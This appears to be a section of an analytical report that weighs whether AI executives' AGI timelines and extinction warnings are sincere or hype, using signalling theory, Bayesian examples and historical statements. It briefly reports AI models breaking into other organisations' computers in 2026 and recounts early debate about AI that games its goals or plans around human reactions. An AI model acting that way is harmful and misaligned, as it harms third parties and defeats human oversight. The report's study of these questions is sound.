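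A prediction can also be neither a lie nor the speaker's best guess. An executive who thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in 2032, but sees a small chance of 2027, might choose to say, truthfully, that it "could come as early as 2027" because that makes the best headline.

A sincere speaker can still be wrong. LeCun called Amodei dishonest, but he also called him "deluded", as The Decoder reports, which implies that Amodei means what he says. LeCun suggested too that Amodei might have a "huge superiority complex" and trust only himself with the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in an AFP report carried by Fortune (2025) that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. Those companies' forecasts can therefore be too early without anyone lying. A founder whose fortune and reputation depend on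 AGI arriving soon may also talk himself into believing that it will.

Proving that the executives are sincere would remove one reason to doubt their predictions, but it would not prove that AGI is near, because the usual reasons to doubt any forecaster would remain.

### Four combinations

The first premise also treats "the predictions" as a single claim. An executive can be sincere in what he says about timelines but not in what he says about danger, or the reverse, and these combinations have different consequences for a pause.

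| Timeline statement | Danger statement | What the executive privately thinks | What follows for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Sincere | AGI is near and could be catastrophic | His testimony supports both parts of the case for an urgent pause |
| Sincere | Insincere | AGI is near and manageable | His testimony supports the urgency, but campaigners need other evidence of danger |
| Insincere | Sincere | AGI could be catastrophic but is further away than he says | There is more time for safety research and treaty talks, so an immediate halt is harder to justify |
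| Insincere | Insincere | AGI is neither close nor especially dangerous | His testimony supports nothing, and the case depends entirely on other evidence |

The charge of recklessness is strongest against an executive who believes both that AGI is near and that it is gravely dangerous. An executive who privately thinks AGI is manageable may be careless or badly mistaken, but he isn't knowingly running a grave risk. One who fears AGI but exaggerates how close it is may believe there is time to make it safe, but he encourages his rivals to hurry by telling everyone it is nearly here.

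The three executives may belong in different rows, and any of them may change rows over a decade. Judging what each one believes requires evidence, including what they said before they had companies to promote.

Sceptics can also separate the two claims. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, but thinks they can do damage by trying. Someone who agrees with Newport has a reason to regulate the companies now that doesn't depend on a date for AGI.

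### What a motivated speaker's word is worth

The second premise is that hype is poor evidence. Economic theory on when to believe someone who wants to be believed supports a more qualified version of that claim.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) calls talk "cheap" when the words themselves carry no penalty for the speaker. It gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company that has to choose a job for her. If she would enjoy the demanding job with high ability but hate it with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

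Most real cases are somewhere in between. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's. In the model, the speaker reports only a rough range that contains the truth, and the listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

A simple version shows why. Suppose an executive knows how near AGI is on a scale from 0 (very distant) to 1 (imminent), and the public considers every point equally likely. He always wants the public to think AGI is 0.1 nearer than it is. If he gave exact figures, he would add 0.1, the public would learn to subtract it, and he would add more. But he can credibly say "soon" for anything above 0.3 and "not soon" for anything below. The public then guesses the middle of the range, 0.65 for "soon" and 0.15 for "not soon". If the truth is exactly 0.3, he wants the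 public to believe 0.4, and both guesses miss that by 0.25, so he has no preference between the two words. Below 0.3, "soon" would exaggerate more than he wants, so he honestly says "not soon". If he wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, he would say "soon" every time, and the public would learn nothing from it.

This model fits executives' use of phrases such as "coming into view" and "a few thousand days" fairly well, though an honest person who was very unsure might use the same phrases. It also raises the question of how much an executive would want to exaggerate. One who is raising tens of billions of dollars may want to exaggerate a lot, but one who promises AGI next year and doesn't deliver it will find it harder to convince people the next time. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with speakers who face some penalty for lying. They still inflate their claims,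 but the claims convey some of the truth. Hedges such as "could" and "as early as" reduce that penalty by making a forecast hard to refute.

#### Paying to be believed

A speaker can do better by backing up the words with a costly signal, an act that someone without the belief would be unlikely to take. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where the signal is education. In its example, employers can't see which workers are more productive. More productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and less productive ones 1. Each unit of education costs a more productive worker 0.5 and a less productive one 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After paying for the education, a less productive worker would have 0.5 left, which is less than the wage of 1 they could get without it. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left,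 which is more. Only the more productive workers therefore gain from getting the education, so employers can tell the two apart.

An action's expense alone is therefore not enough to show what an executive believes. If education were equally difficult and expensive for both kinds of worker, they would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, an executive who expects AGI in two years might build a huge, very expensive data centre, but so might one who expects only a profitable chatbot business. Delaying a lucrative model because it seems dangerous is more informative, since an executive who thought the model was safe would lose the revenue for much less benefit than one who thought it was dangerous.

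#### Statements against interest

American evidence law has a similar rule for words. Federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that one side offers to prove what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for some statements against interest when the speaker cannot or will not testify. The statement must have been so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

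Such a statement does not make everything else the speaker says more credible. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's car. Harris admitted that he was transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He then refused to testify, and the trial judge let a federal agent repeat his whole confession. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the exception covers only the individual remarks that incriminate the speaker. Justice O'Connor wrote that one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth, particularly when the true part makes the liar look bad.

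That warning is useful for reading executives, who often make several claims together. One may say that AI could be catastrophic, that it will arrive within two years, that his company is more careful than its rivals and that Congress should pass a certain kind of law. If the first claim goes against his interests, it deserves some extra credit. The other three could all help his business, and they deserve no extra credit for appearing alongside it.

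### A worked example

Numbers make the second premise more precise. Suppose a listener thinks, based on independent forecasts, that there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. An executive then says it is coming soon. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the executive is to say this if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose AGI is near in 30 of 100 possible worlds, and executives would say "soon" 90% of the time whether or not it is near. A listener would then hear "soon" in 27 of the 30 worlds where AGI is near and in 63 of the 70 where it isn't. AGI is near in 27 of those 90 worlds, or 30%, the same probability as before the executives spoke.

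Now suppose executives would say "soon" with probability 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it isn't. The listener hears "soon" in 27 of the 30 worlds where AGI is near and 42 of the 70 where it isn't. Hearing it therefore raises the listener's estimate that AGI is near from 30% to about 39% (27 out of 69), even though the executives have a strong motive to exaggerate.

A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence. Suppose an executive says that AGI is so close that regulators should halt his own company's training runs. Because a halt would hurt his company so much, perhaps he would say this with probability 0.6 if AGI were near and only 0.1 if it weren't. Take a listener who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. Out of 100 such cases, he would hear the statement in 18 where AGI is near and 7 where it isn't, so hearing it should raise his estimate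 to 18 out of 25, or 72%.

| What the executive says | Probability of saying it if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soon", as pure hype | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| "Soon", with a motive to exaggerate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| A statement against interest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% |

The probabilities are invented, but the lesson from the top row doesn't depend on them. A listener who learns that a prediction was pure hype should return to their prior, the estimate they had before anybody spoke, and go no lower. Someone who went from 30% to 39% on an executive's word, then learned that he would have said it anyway, should go back to 30%, not to 5%. The second premise is therefore right that hype weakens the case for urgency, but only by the amount the executives' words had added.

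Executives' predictions would count as evidence against AGI being near only if executives said "soon" more often when it was far away. That could happen if they promised more as their finances got worse. Serazio says the sales pitch has become "more frenzied" as the economics of AI have become more precarious, and Baker thinks warnings are a way to excite increasingly sceptical investors. If executives said "soon" with probability 0.9 when AGI was distant and 0.6 when it was near, hearing it would lower a 30% estimate that AGI is near to about 22%. But neither Serazio nor Baker shows that the claims become stronger when the technology is doing badly, and rapid technical progress also gives executives something to boast about.

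By the same arithmetic, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an executive's declining to say "soon" would reduce the estimate from 30% to about 10%. A denial from someone who profits from optimism therefore deserves more attention than another confident forecast.

Campaigners often cite several executives together, but this strengthens their case less than it seems to. Three independent statements, each with a 0.9 chance of being made if true and 0.6 if false, would raise the listener's confidence from 30% to 59%. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have followed the same research and competed for the same engineers, and Altman and Amodei used to work together, so their statements are far from independent. If all three would be wrong for the same reason, the second and third statements add very little evidence.

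### Whether a warning costs the speaker anything

Predicting that AGI is coming soon helps a company by giving investors a reason to pay for data centres today and engineers a reason to join. Warning that its product may kill people seems to hurt the company, because it invites regulation and lawsuits and may frighten away customers and staff.

Critics deny that the warnings hurt the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sorts their explanations for the warnings into three kinds. The warnings may advertise the product, distract people from the harm it does now, or bring about regulatory capture, in which the leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

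Serazio explains the warnings as advertising, since a technology that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to draw attention away from data theft and energy use (Goudarzi, 2023). Jensen Huang of Nvidia has accused Amodei of wanting to control the industry, which is close to an accusation of regulatory capture. Amodei angrily denied it in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). Baker suspects that the companies also want subsidies and protection from liability. He thinks they have more reason to worry about a smaller disaster, such as an AI system destroying a bank's records, because it would bankrupt the company responsible.

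Alexander thinks all three explanations are clearly false, and that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". But his strongest evidence is about whether the fear is sincere, and an executive can profit from a sincere fear. Someone judging the warning as testimony would need to know whether the executive would have given it even if he didn't profit from it.

The disagreement greatly affects how much a warning should raise a listener's estimate of the danger. Suppose a listener gives a 30% chance that AGI would be catastrophic. If an executive is 60% likely to issue a warning when AGI would be catastrophic and 10% likely when it wouldn't, the warning raises the estimate to 72%. If the critics are right that warnings are good for business, the 10% might be 40%, and the estimate rises only to 39%.

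The answer probably depends on what the speaker says and who is listening. Axios reports that people saw Hubinger's post either as a disastrous gaffe or as "fear marketing" shortly before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Those readings imply opposite views of whether the post served Anthropic's interests. Hubinger also said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The power of a technology that could end the world might excite investors, but it is harder to see why they would be pleased to hear that the company doesn't know how to control it.

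An executive also takes less legal risk by warning about human extinction than by admitting that a product already on sale has a particular dangerous fault. The admission would help future plaintiffs, whereas nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Specific admissions about a company's own failures therefore deserve more weight than general warnings about AI, even though the warnings are more alarming.

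### Motive and truth

Executives' profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, though people often reason as if it does. Gizmodo says readers can either dismiss Altman as unserious and assume that humanity should do nothing, or take the chief executives at their word. But dismissing Altman doesn't justify doing nothing. If he is unserious, his opinion is worthless as evidence, and the danger is whatever it was before he spoke. Similarly, a drug company's profits are a good reason to want an independent trial of its drug, but they don't show that the drug doesn't work.

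Yudkowsky and Soares make this point on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They grant that a financial motive is slight evidence about how far to trust the executives, but argue that it isn't evidence about whether an AI smarter than people would be friendly. They want readers to judge that from arguments about the technology. They add that they were warning against the race to build such systems years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

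This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it limits how campaigners can use the executives' words. ControlAI's "even the CEOs" argument is persuasive only if the speakers' motives matter, so a campaigner who relies on it can't call motives irrelevant when a critic points out that frightening claims are also good marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares are in a stronger position because their argument doesn't depend on what executives say.

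Sceptics can also attack the claim itself. Newport, for example, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build superintelligence, which technical evidence could prove right or wrong. An argument that only exposes the executives' motives can show, at most, that we shouldn't take their word for it.

#### Alarm without belief

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* tries to avoid the dilemma. The writer imagines a neighbour, Tom, an amateur chemist who says his experiment might help cure cancer or might blow up the apartment building. Tom could be lying or deluded, but the writer calls the police anyway. In another example, a driver tells his passenger that he has attached a bomb to the car, and the passenger should be extremely alarmed "whether or not you believe me". The writer doubts that AGI will kill everyone, but thinks people who say their work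 might do so should prove it safe or stop.

The argument works well for Tom, partly because he has nothing to gain. People don't normally tell their neighbours such things unless there is a bomb or something is badly wrong with them, and the police should visit in either case. AI executives may have a commercial reason to talk this way, so their words are weaker evidence than his. The police can also search an apartment in an hour, whereas a pause in AI development could delay medical advances and would need rival governments to cooperate. When being wrong could mean human extinction, even a doubtful admission justifies sending government inspectors into the laboratories, but the admission alone doesn't justify halting training before they report.

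## Hype: the charge and the evidence on what the executives believe

If the executives' warnings are hype, their behaviour should depend on what the hype is for, so each of the critics' accusations can be checked against what the executives have done.

| Alleged purpose | What we should see if it explains the warnings |
|---|---|
| To sell products and shares | Anyone with AI to sell warns about it, especially when raising money, and worries less in private |
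| To distract from present harms | People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, and politicians neglect those problems |
| To keep out rivals | Executives are at their most alarming in front of lawmakers, and they ask for rules that cost newcomers more than themselves |

Whatever the purpose, the executives should also have begun warning only once they had companies to promote.

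### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender described the March 2023 pause letter as "dripping with #AIHype", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. Critics who share her view think ChatGPT is autocomplete on steroids and nowhere near the kind of AGI that could threaten humanity. They think the letter makes such systems sound far more capable than they are by treating them as a danger to civilisation. Many signatories had no AI to sell, so the complaint is about the effect of such warnings, whatever the signatories intended.

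Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, accuses AI businesses of having a financial motive. They have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he says in Barfield's report. LeCun, who has called Amodei both deluded and dishonest, also has a commercial interest. Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

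For years, most leaders of the biggest technology companies played down fears about AI, which they presumably wouldn't have done if frightening people were a good way to sell it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Yet Huang was happy to refer to AGI's arrival in September 2026, so he evidently thinks he can advertise the technology's power without adding that it might kill everyone.

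But these companies were in a different position from OpenAI and Anthropic. They already had very profitable businesses that new regulation could damage, and they didn't need to persuade investors to fund a product that might be years away. An alarming story could hurt Microsoft and still help a young company raise money and recruit researchers. So the contrast is good evidence against the general idea that fear sells AI, but much weaker evidence about the two companies whose leaders warn the most.

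The timing of the warnings is more useful evidence. In February 2023, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and *The Intelligence Age*, his essay of September 2024, doesn't mention extinction. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* a month later, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Both men were putting less emphasis on doom while their companies needed more and more money, which is some evidence that it wasn't a sales pitch.

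The warnings became much louder in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had just said AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. A critic can point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but several companies' models had also broken into other organisations' computers that summer, which would alarm a sincere executive. The timing in 2026 fits either advertising or sincere alarm, but advertising does not easily explain the quieter years of 2023 and 2024.

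### Fear as a way to win favourable rules

Kersting also accuses the companies of trying to make everyone depend on them. He imitates an executive who says "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it" and offers to sacrifice himself for the public. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Andrew Ng objected to the 2023 letter partly because he thought it would be anti-competitive for governments to pause technologies they don't understand.

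Ng and Reason are mostly describing consequences. A licensing law might drive small companies out of business even if everyone who lobbied for it was terrified of AI. That would be a reason to oppose the law, but not evidence of why an executive wanted it.

Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023 is stronger evidence about motive, because an executive who wanted to scare lawmakers into protecting his company could hardly have had a better opportunity. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic impacts as possible areas of concern. The accusation would lead us to expect him to stress extinction, but he left it out, although he signed the extinction statement that same month. He seems to adjust his account of the danger to suit his audience, so quoting only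 one of these statements would give a misleading idea of his view.

Altman asked for regulation before he ran an AI company. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints two posts from February of that year, when he was head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He wanted governments to monitor groups developing superhuman machine intelligence and to require safeguards past a certain point, such as working only on computers with no network connection. Governments would also fund groups that complied. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Altman had no AI laboratory of his own at the time, and he proposed that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Both facts count against a critic who sees the beginnings of regulatory capture in that sentence.

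OpenAI was less keen on regulation when a state legislature proposed binding rules. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI's opposition shows that its enthusiasm for regulation had limits. It doesn't prove, as some people claim, that the companies never wanted regulation and so can't have been using fear to get it, because a company trying to burden its rivals would also oppose a bill aimed mainly at itself.

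In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) criticizes the essay in which Amodei called on the industry to slow down that September. Amodei wanted the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training processes, and to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Legum calls these solutions "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is restraining its own development. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the accusation of capture. If he is right about the proposals, they wouldn't keep any competitor out of the market, though they might help the companies avoid something stricter. The limit on progress most deserves a competition lawyer's attention, because if the leading companies agreed on how fast everyone could advance, they could also be agreeing to keep their lead.

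### Extinction as a distraction

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to a catastrophe their products might cause one day, instead of casting doubt on the harm they do today. He writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster.

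Kayser-Bril's main evidence is that politicians changed what they talked about. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that dealt with problems such as discrimination. Musk and others then signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, which none of the executives who signed observed. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she went on to push for weakening much of the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

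Musk signed the letter calling for a moratorium, then launched his own AI company in July 2023, which is a good reason to doubt him. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed it, so they had no promise to break. If the companies talked about extinction to avoid European regulation, it partly backfired, because the AI Act became law in 2024 with additional duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

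The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could also explain the change of subject. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against a similar argument. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* had blamed the doomsday story for encouraging investment and letting a narrow group of technology executives dominate debates about regulation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused the growth, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They add that many academics and politicians signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Uuk works for the Future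 of Life Institute, so he isn't neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on his neutrality.

#### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

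Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant it would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly on the same scale, by 0.18 and 0.12, when they should have fallen if extinction were distracting people. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the 0.12 increase could easily have been chance.

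A supporter of the distraction theory could cite one result. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many, a few results will look meaningful by chance. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

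But participants read only five headlines, once, and Kayser-Bril's argument is about politicians. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister has a limited number of officials, and those who spend the year on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. Testing for this effect would require counting bills, inspections and research grants before and after 2023. At least one American politician is a counterexample. The senator who wants to ban superintelligence filled his earlier data centre bill mostly with findings about jobs.

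Even if warnings about extinction do distract people from issues such as copyright, that would be weak evidence of what the executives believe, because an executive who fears extinction might also welcome the distraction.

### Before they had companies to promote

Alexander claims that AI company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. Alexander's main evidence about Amodei is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei spent the day discussing strategy with Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published an edited 62-page transcript.

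Amodei clearly took the subject seriously, but he was one of the sceptics in the discussion. Yudkowsky described an AI that is meant to maximise happiness but learns to maximise the number of smiling faces instead, and so fills the universe with tiny smiles. MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements lists Amodei and Steinhardt as finding this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI built only to answer questions. Amodei doubted that uninterpretable machine-learning components would necessarily make a system dangerous. However, an AI that planned around how people would react to its own statements seemed dangerous to him, and he agreed that it was logically possible for a powerful AI to care only about paperclips.

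The transcript is good evidence that Amodei was interested in the danger years before he could profit from it, but not that he was already giving today's warnings. His alarm grew later, much of it before he founded Anthropic, although a critic might observe that it grew along with his financial stake. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarises a talk with him that July, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. Amodei was worried that researchers knew far more about making AI predict and act than about giving it complicated goals. He thought they might catch up if AGI took a long time, but that the risk would be much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling".

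Amodei also acted on his worry inside OpenAI. According to the New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as the company's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley remembers Brockman repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" No investors or reporters were in the room to impress. If Hedley's memory is accurate, Amodei's fear was real by 2017, and Brockman, who would announce "the AGI era" in 2026, was focused on the competition.

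Altman's first post of February 2015 is much more alarming than anything Amodei said in 2013. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that it wouldn't have to be evil to wipe us out. It might do so while pursuing some other goal, much as we wash bacteria off our hands without hating them. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". OpenAI didn't yet exist, but Altman was soon thinking about something like it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a private message he sent to Musk three months later. He had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

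At Google DeepMind, the best early record belongs to Shane Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades ago, before DeepMind existed. He also used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes the 2011 interview, in which he talked candidly about the chance of human extinction. He did have a company by then, since DeepMind was a year old, but the subject was more likely to make him look strange than to attract customers.

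### Do the old fears support the new dates?

Alexander is defending the sincerity of the danger statements. The early record is much less help with the timeline statements.

| When | Speaker | Position at the time | What he said about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Legg | Researcher, before DeepMind | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 |
| October 2013 | Amodei | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics | Google might match human vision "maybe within 10 or 20 years"; no date for AGI |
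| February 2015 | Altman | Head of Y Combinator | Superhuman machine intelligence "probably still decades away" |
| July 2017 | Amodei | Researcher at OpenAI | Left the date open |

In 2015 Altman feared machine intelligence but expected it to be decades away. By September 2024 he thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Nobody can tell from the 2015 posts whether he moved the date because AI had improved or because he now had a company to finance. He wrote in 2015 that neural networks were already doing better than he had expected, so he was changing his mind in response to results before he had a laboratory. But he also wrote that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away.

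Legg is the exception, because he can't have chosen 2028 to help sell shares in a company that didn't yet exist. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he still expects AGI around that year. Hassabis reached a similar date in October 2026. The two have worked together since 2010, so this isn't independent confirmation, but Hassabis doesn't seem to have simply copied Legg, since he was giving later dates until early 2026.

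Legg's record also shows that a sincere forecaster can be too optimistic. In December 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years on his blog, where he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. He meant a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language for itself and could solve simple new problems. No such system existed at the end of 2019.

### What insiders say about private views

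When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If their warnings were advertising, they should be calmer when customers and investors can't hear them. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. In general, he said, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger agreed that the belief was earnest.

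Coxon's account fits what Altman did in Washington in 2023, when he gave Congress a much milder list of dangers than he had given his blog's readers. But the account is second-hand, and Coxon doesn't name the executives or their company. All three of these witnesses also knew Anthropic best, and people who fear AI are especially likely to apply for jobs there. This self-selection might also explain what Marks noticed about seniority. Senior staff may worry more because they know more about unreleased models, or because the people who joined earliest were already worried. Their fear is partly evidence about the technology if the first explanation is right, but mostly reflects who joins Anthropic if the second is.

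Axios reporters say they talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". The reporters consider it reckless to ignore people who can see models the public can't, but they admit that warnings this vague are impossible to validate.

The evidence on OpenAI also includes years of private emails, released because of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes one from 2017, in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked whether Altman's wish to be chief executive had to do with "political goals". OpenAI's founders were arguing in private over who would control AGI five years before ChatGPT, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had thought of it as a slogan.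 The emails don't show when they expected AGI to arrive, and by 2026 Brockman was calling it a "spiritual concept".

### How much of the "corporate plot" survives

Alexander also argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there, citing a survey of AI researchers as well as individuals. Hinton left Google to warn people and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found a non-profit, has spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The companies plainly didn't invent the fear, but that is better evidence that the danger deserves attention than of why Altman talks about it.

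Events since 2023 have strengthened his other argument, that such a plot would be very stupid. If the executives talked about extinction to get light regulation and please investors, they now face Sanders's bill, whose sponsors quote the companies' own statements against them. A cynical executive would probably have stopped talking about extinction by now, although people do sometimes adopt stupid plans.

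That is a strong case against the charge of deliberate deception about danger, but a much weaker one against the milder charge that the executives believe in the danger and may sometimes exaggerate it, which is Krueger's view. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, he calls the idea that extinction is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because people in the field were worried decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He commends the executives for acknowledging the risk. He thinks they want somebody to step in and defuse the race but don't believe anyone can. Krueger believes governments could, by restricting the supply of chips and of energy for data centres.

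Krueger's reading explains more of the record than either a plot or pure sincerity does. It accounts for both the fear that Amodei showed inside OpenAI and that Coxon heard at Anthropic, and the way Altman's public warnings grew stronger or weaker depending on his audience. The evidence of sincere fear is strongest for Amodei. Altman was evidently frightened in 2015, but he has said so many different things since then that his present view is hard to establish. The evidence for Hassabis is limited to the early record of a colleague, Legg, and Hassabis's own rather measured explanation of why he signed the extinction statement.

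Altman's own remarks illustrate how fear and salesmanship can coexist. At a conference in June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that at the same event he said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama. Someone who holds both views can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still choose the date that investors would most like to hear.

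## Urgency without the executives' word

The dates in some of the executives' forecasts have now passed, so anyone can check them without deciding what the speakers believed. If the forecasts proved inaccurate, or were hype, the case for urgency is only as strong as the evidence from other people.

### The executives' record so far

Almost all the forecasts whose dates have passed are Amodei's. The dates that Altman and Hassabis gave are still in the future. Amodei has been more willing to predict what will happen within months, so it is easier to show when he is wrong.

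| When | Amodei's forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Chatbots can hold such a conversation, but he named no test | Roughly right |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code that October, nearly all by January 2026 | Late at Anthropic, missed elsewhere |
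| March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" at Anthropic, 75% of new code at Google | Right at Anthropic, a near miss at Google |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its ASL-3 danger level | December 2025 | Anthropic applied the matching safeguards in May 2025 | On time, by the company's own judgement |
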